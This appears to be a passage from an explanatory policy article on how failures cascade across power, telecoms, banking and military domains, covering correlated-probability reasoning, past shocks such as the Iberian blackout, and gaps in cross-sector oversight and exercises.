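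Governments have seldom answered a cyberattack with force. Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran in September 2022, about two months after an attack on its government computers. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. Working out who is responsible also takes time. Days after the attacks on American water systems in July 2026, the FBI still hadn't named an attacker in its notice. The delay frustrates politicians, but it helps prevent retaliation against the wrong country.

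### What happens when the links share a cause

Suppose each of the four links has a probability of 0.2 once all the earlier ones have happened. The whole chain then has a probability of

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

or 1 in 625 break-ins. As with common-mode failures, multiplying gives the wrong answer if the links share a cause.

For example, one break-in in ten might belong to a campaign by a hostile state that has also prepared the fakes, chosen a weak bank and moved forces to the border. If each link has a probability of 0.8 in a campaign and about 0.13 otherwise, its average probability over all break-ins is still 0.2. But the probability of the whole chain is about 0.041, or 1 in 24, which is 26 times the first answer. Each link that happens makes a campaign more likely, so the probability of the next link rises from 0.2 to 0.4, then 0.67, then 0.77.

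An accident, as well as an attack, can cause failures in more than one domain. For example, an outage can start rumours about a bank and also stop the bank from texting its customers to deny them. Safeguards that depend on each other should therefore count as fewer than they appear to be.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies similar reasoning to much larger disasters. It argues that every step needs its own evidence, because evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest. It also warns that we can't tell how much blocking one route reduces the overall risk until someone has checked the alternatives. For instance, a government might retaliate for the power cut alone, without any trouble at a bank. The 0.0016 is the probability of one particular sequence of events, and the probability of a military response by any route must be at least as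 high.

### Most shocks fade

The false reports of 2013, 2023 and 2025 moved markets for half an hour at most. Card payments were 9% above normal the day after the Iberian blackout and 33% above normal two days after it, as people bought what they had missed. CaixaBank estimated that the blackout cost Spain nearly €400 million, less than a tenth of a percentage point of GDP (The Brussels Times' *Blackout cost Spain €400 million*, 2025).

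The data-centre strikes are an exception. On 24 March 2026, about three weeks after the first strikes, Amazon's status page still listed services in Bahrain as disrupted, and Reuters had reported a second disruption there that month (w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*, 2026). This kind of disruption can last longer than one caused by a false headline, which a correction can reverse, because a damaged building needs repairs and may be hit again during a war.

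No documented failure has spread all the way from a utility to a bank run to a military strike. That is only somewhat reassuring, because twenty years without such an event are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a probability of up to 14% a year. For the four years since ChatGPT appeared, the limit is 53%. A better reason for optimism is that the shocks were stopped by things people can identify and maintain, such as backup power at the payment systems and quick denials by people who could see the Pentagon. On this evidence, failures cross between domains quite often but usually weaken on the way.

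### Who sees the whole chain?

After the Iberian blackout, grid operators investigated voltage, the Portuguese telecoms regulator investigated phones, and the Bank of Spain investigated payments. Cremades and colleagues had no data on the power and telecoms companies because those companies are outside the Bank of Spain's remit. They concluded that payment systems can't be made resilient in isolation and called for joint plans with those sectors.

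National governments have the broadest view across these domains, but they still divide the risks. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register describes how a nationwide power failure would disrupt phones, water and fuel. But it treats AI separately, as a long-term "chronic" risk, so it doesn't trace how a faulty model's effects could spread from one sector to the next. In the US, each sector has its own lead agency and CISA coordinates them, while the Pentagon oversees weapons. The EU's 2022 directive on critical entities requires member states to assess how sectors depend on each other, but most of its duties for operators don't apply to banks or digital infrastructure, which have their own laws.

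Exercises can show how a failure in one sector affects others. NERC's GridEx, held every two years, lets power companies practise with government agencies and other industries. Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by a NATO-accredited cyber centre in Estonia, is broader. Its teams defend an invented country's power, water, financial and military systems while handling legal questions and the media. However, it mainly trains specialists, and a minister who has never taken part may have to decide whether to retaliate.

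Zachary Kallenborn, who co-wrote a study of globally critical infrastructure, told Kahn that after many talks with senior officials he had found that "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way". That is one researcher's impression, and secret planning may be better than he knows. But AI makes systematic planning harder because, as Thapa and colleagues point out, shared models and data can carry a failure along routes that don't appear on a map of physical connections.

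A government could ask every important operator which cloud sites and AI models it depends on, and how many hours it could run without each. The complete answers would also give an attacker a list of targets. One way to limit this risk is for a single agency to hold the list and tell operators only when too many of them depend on the same supplier.
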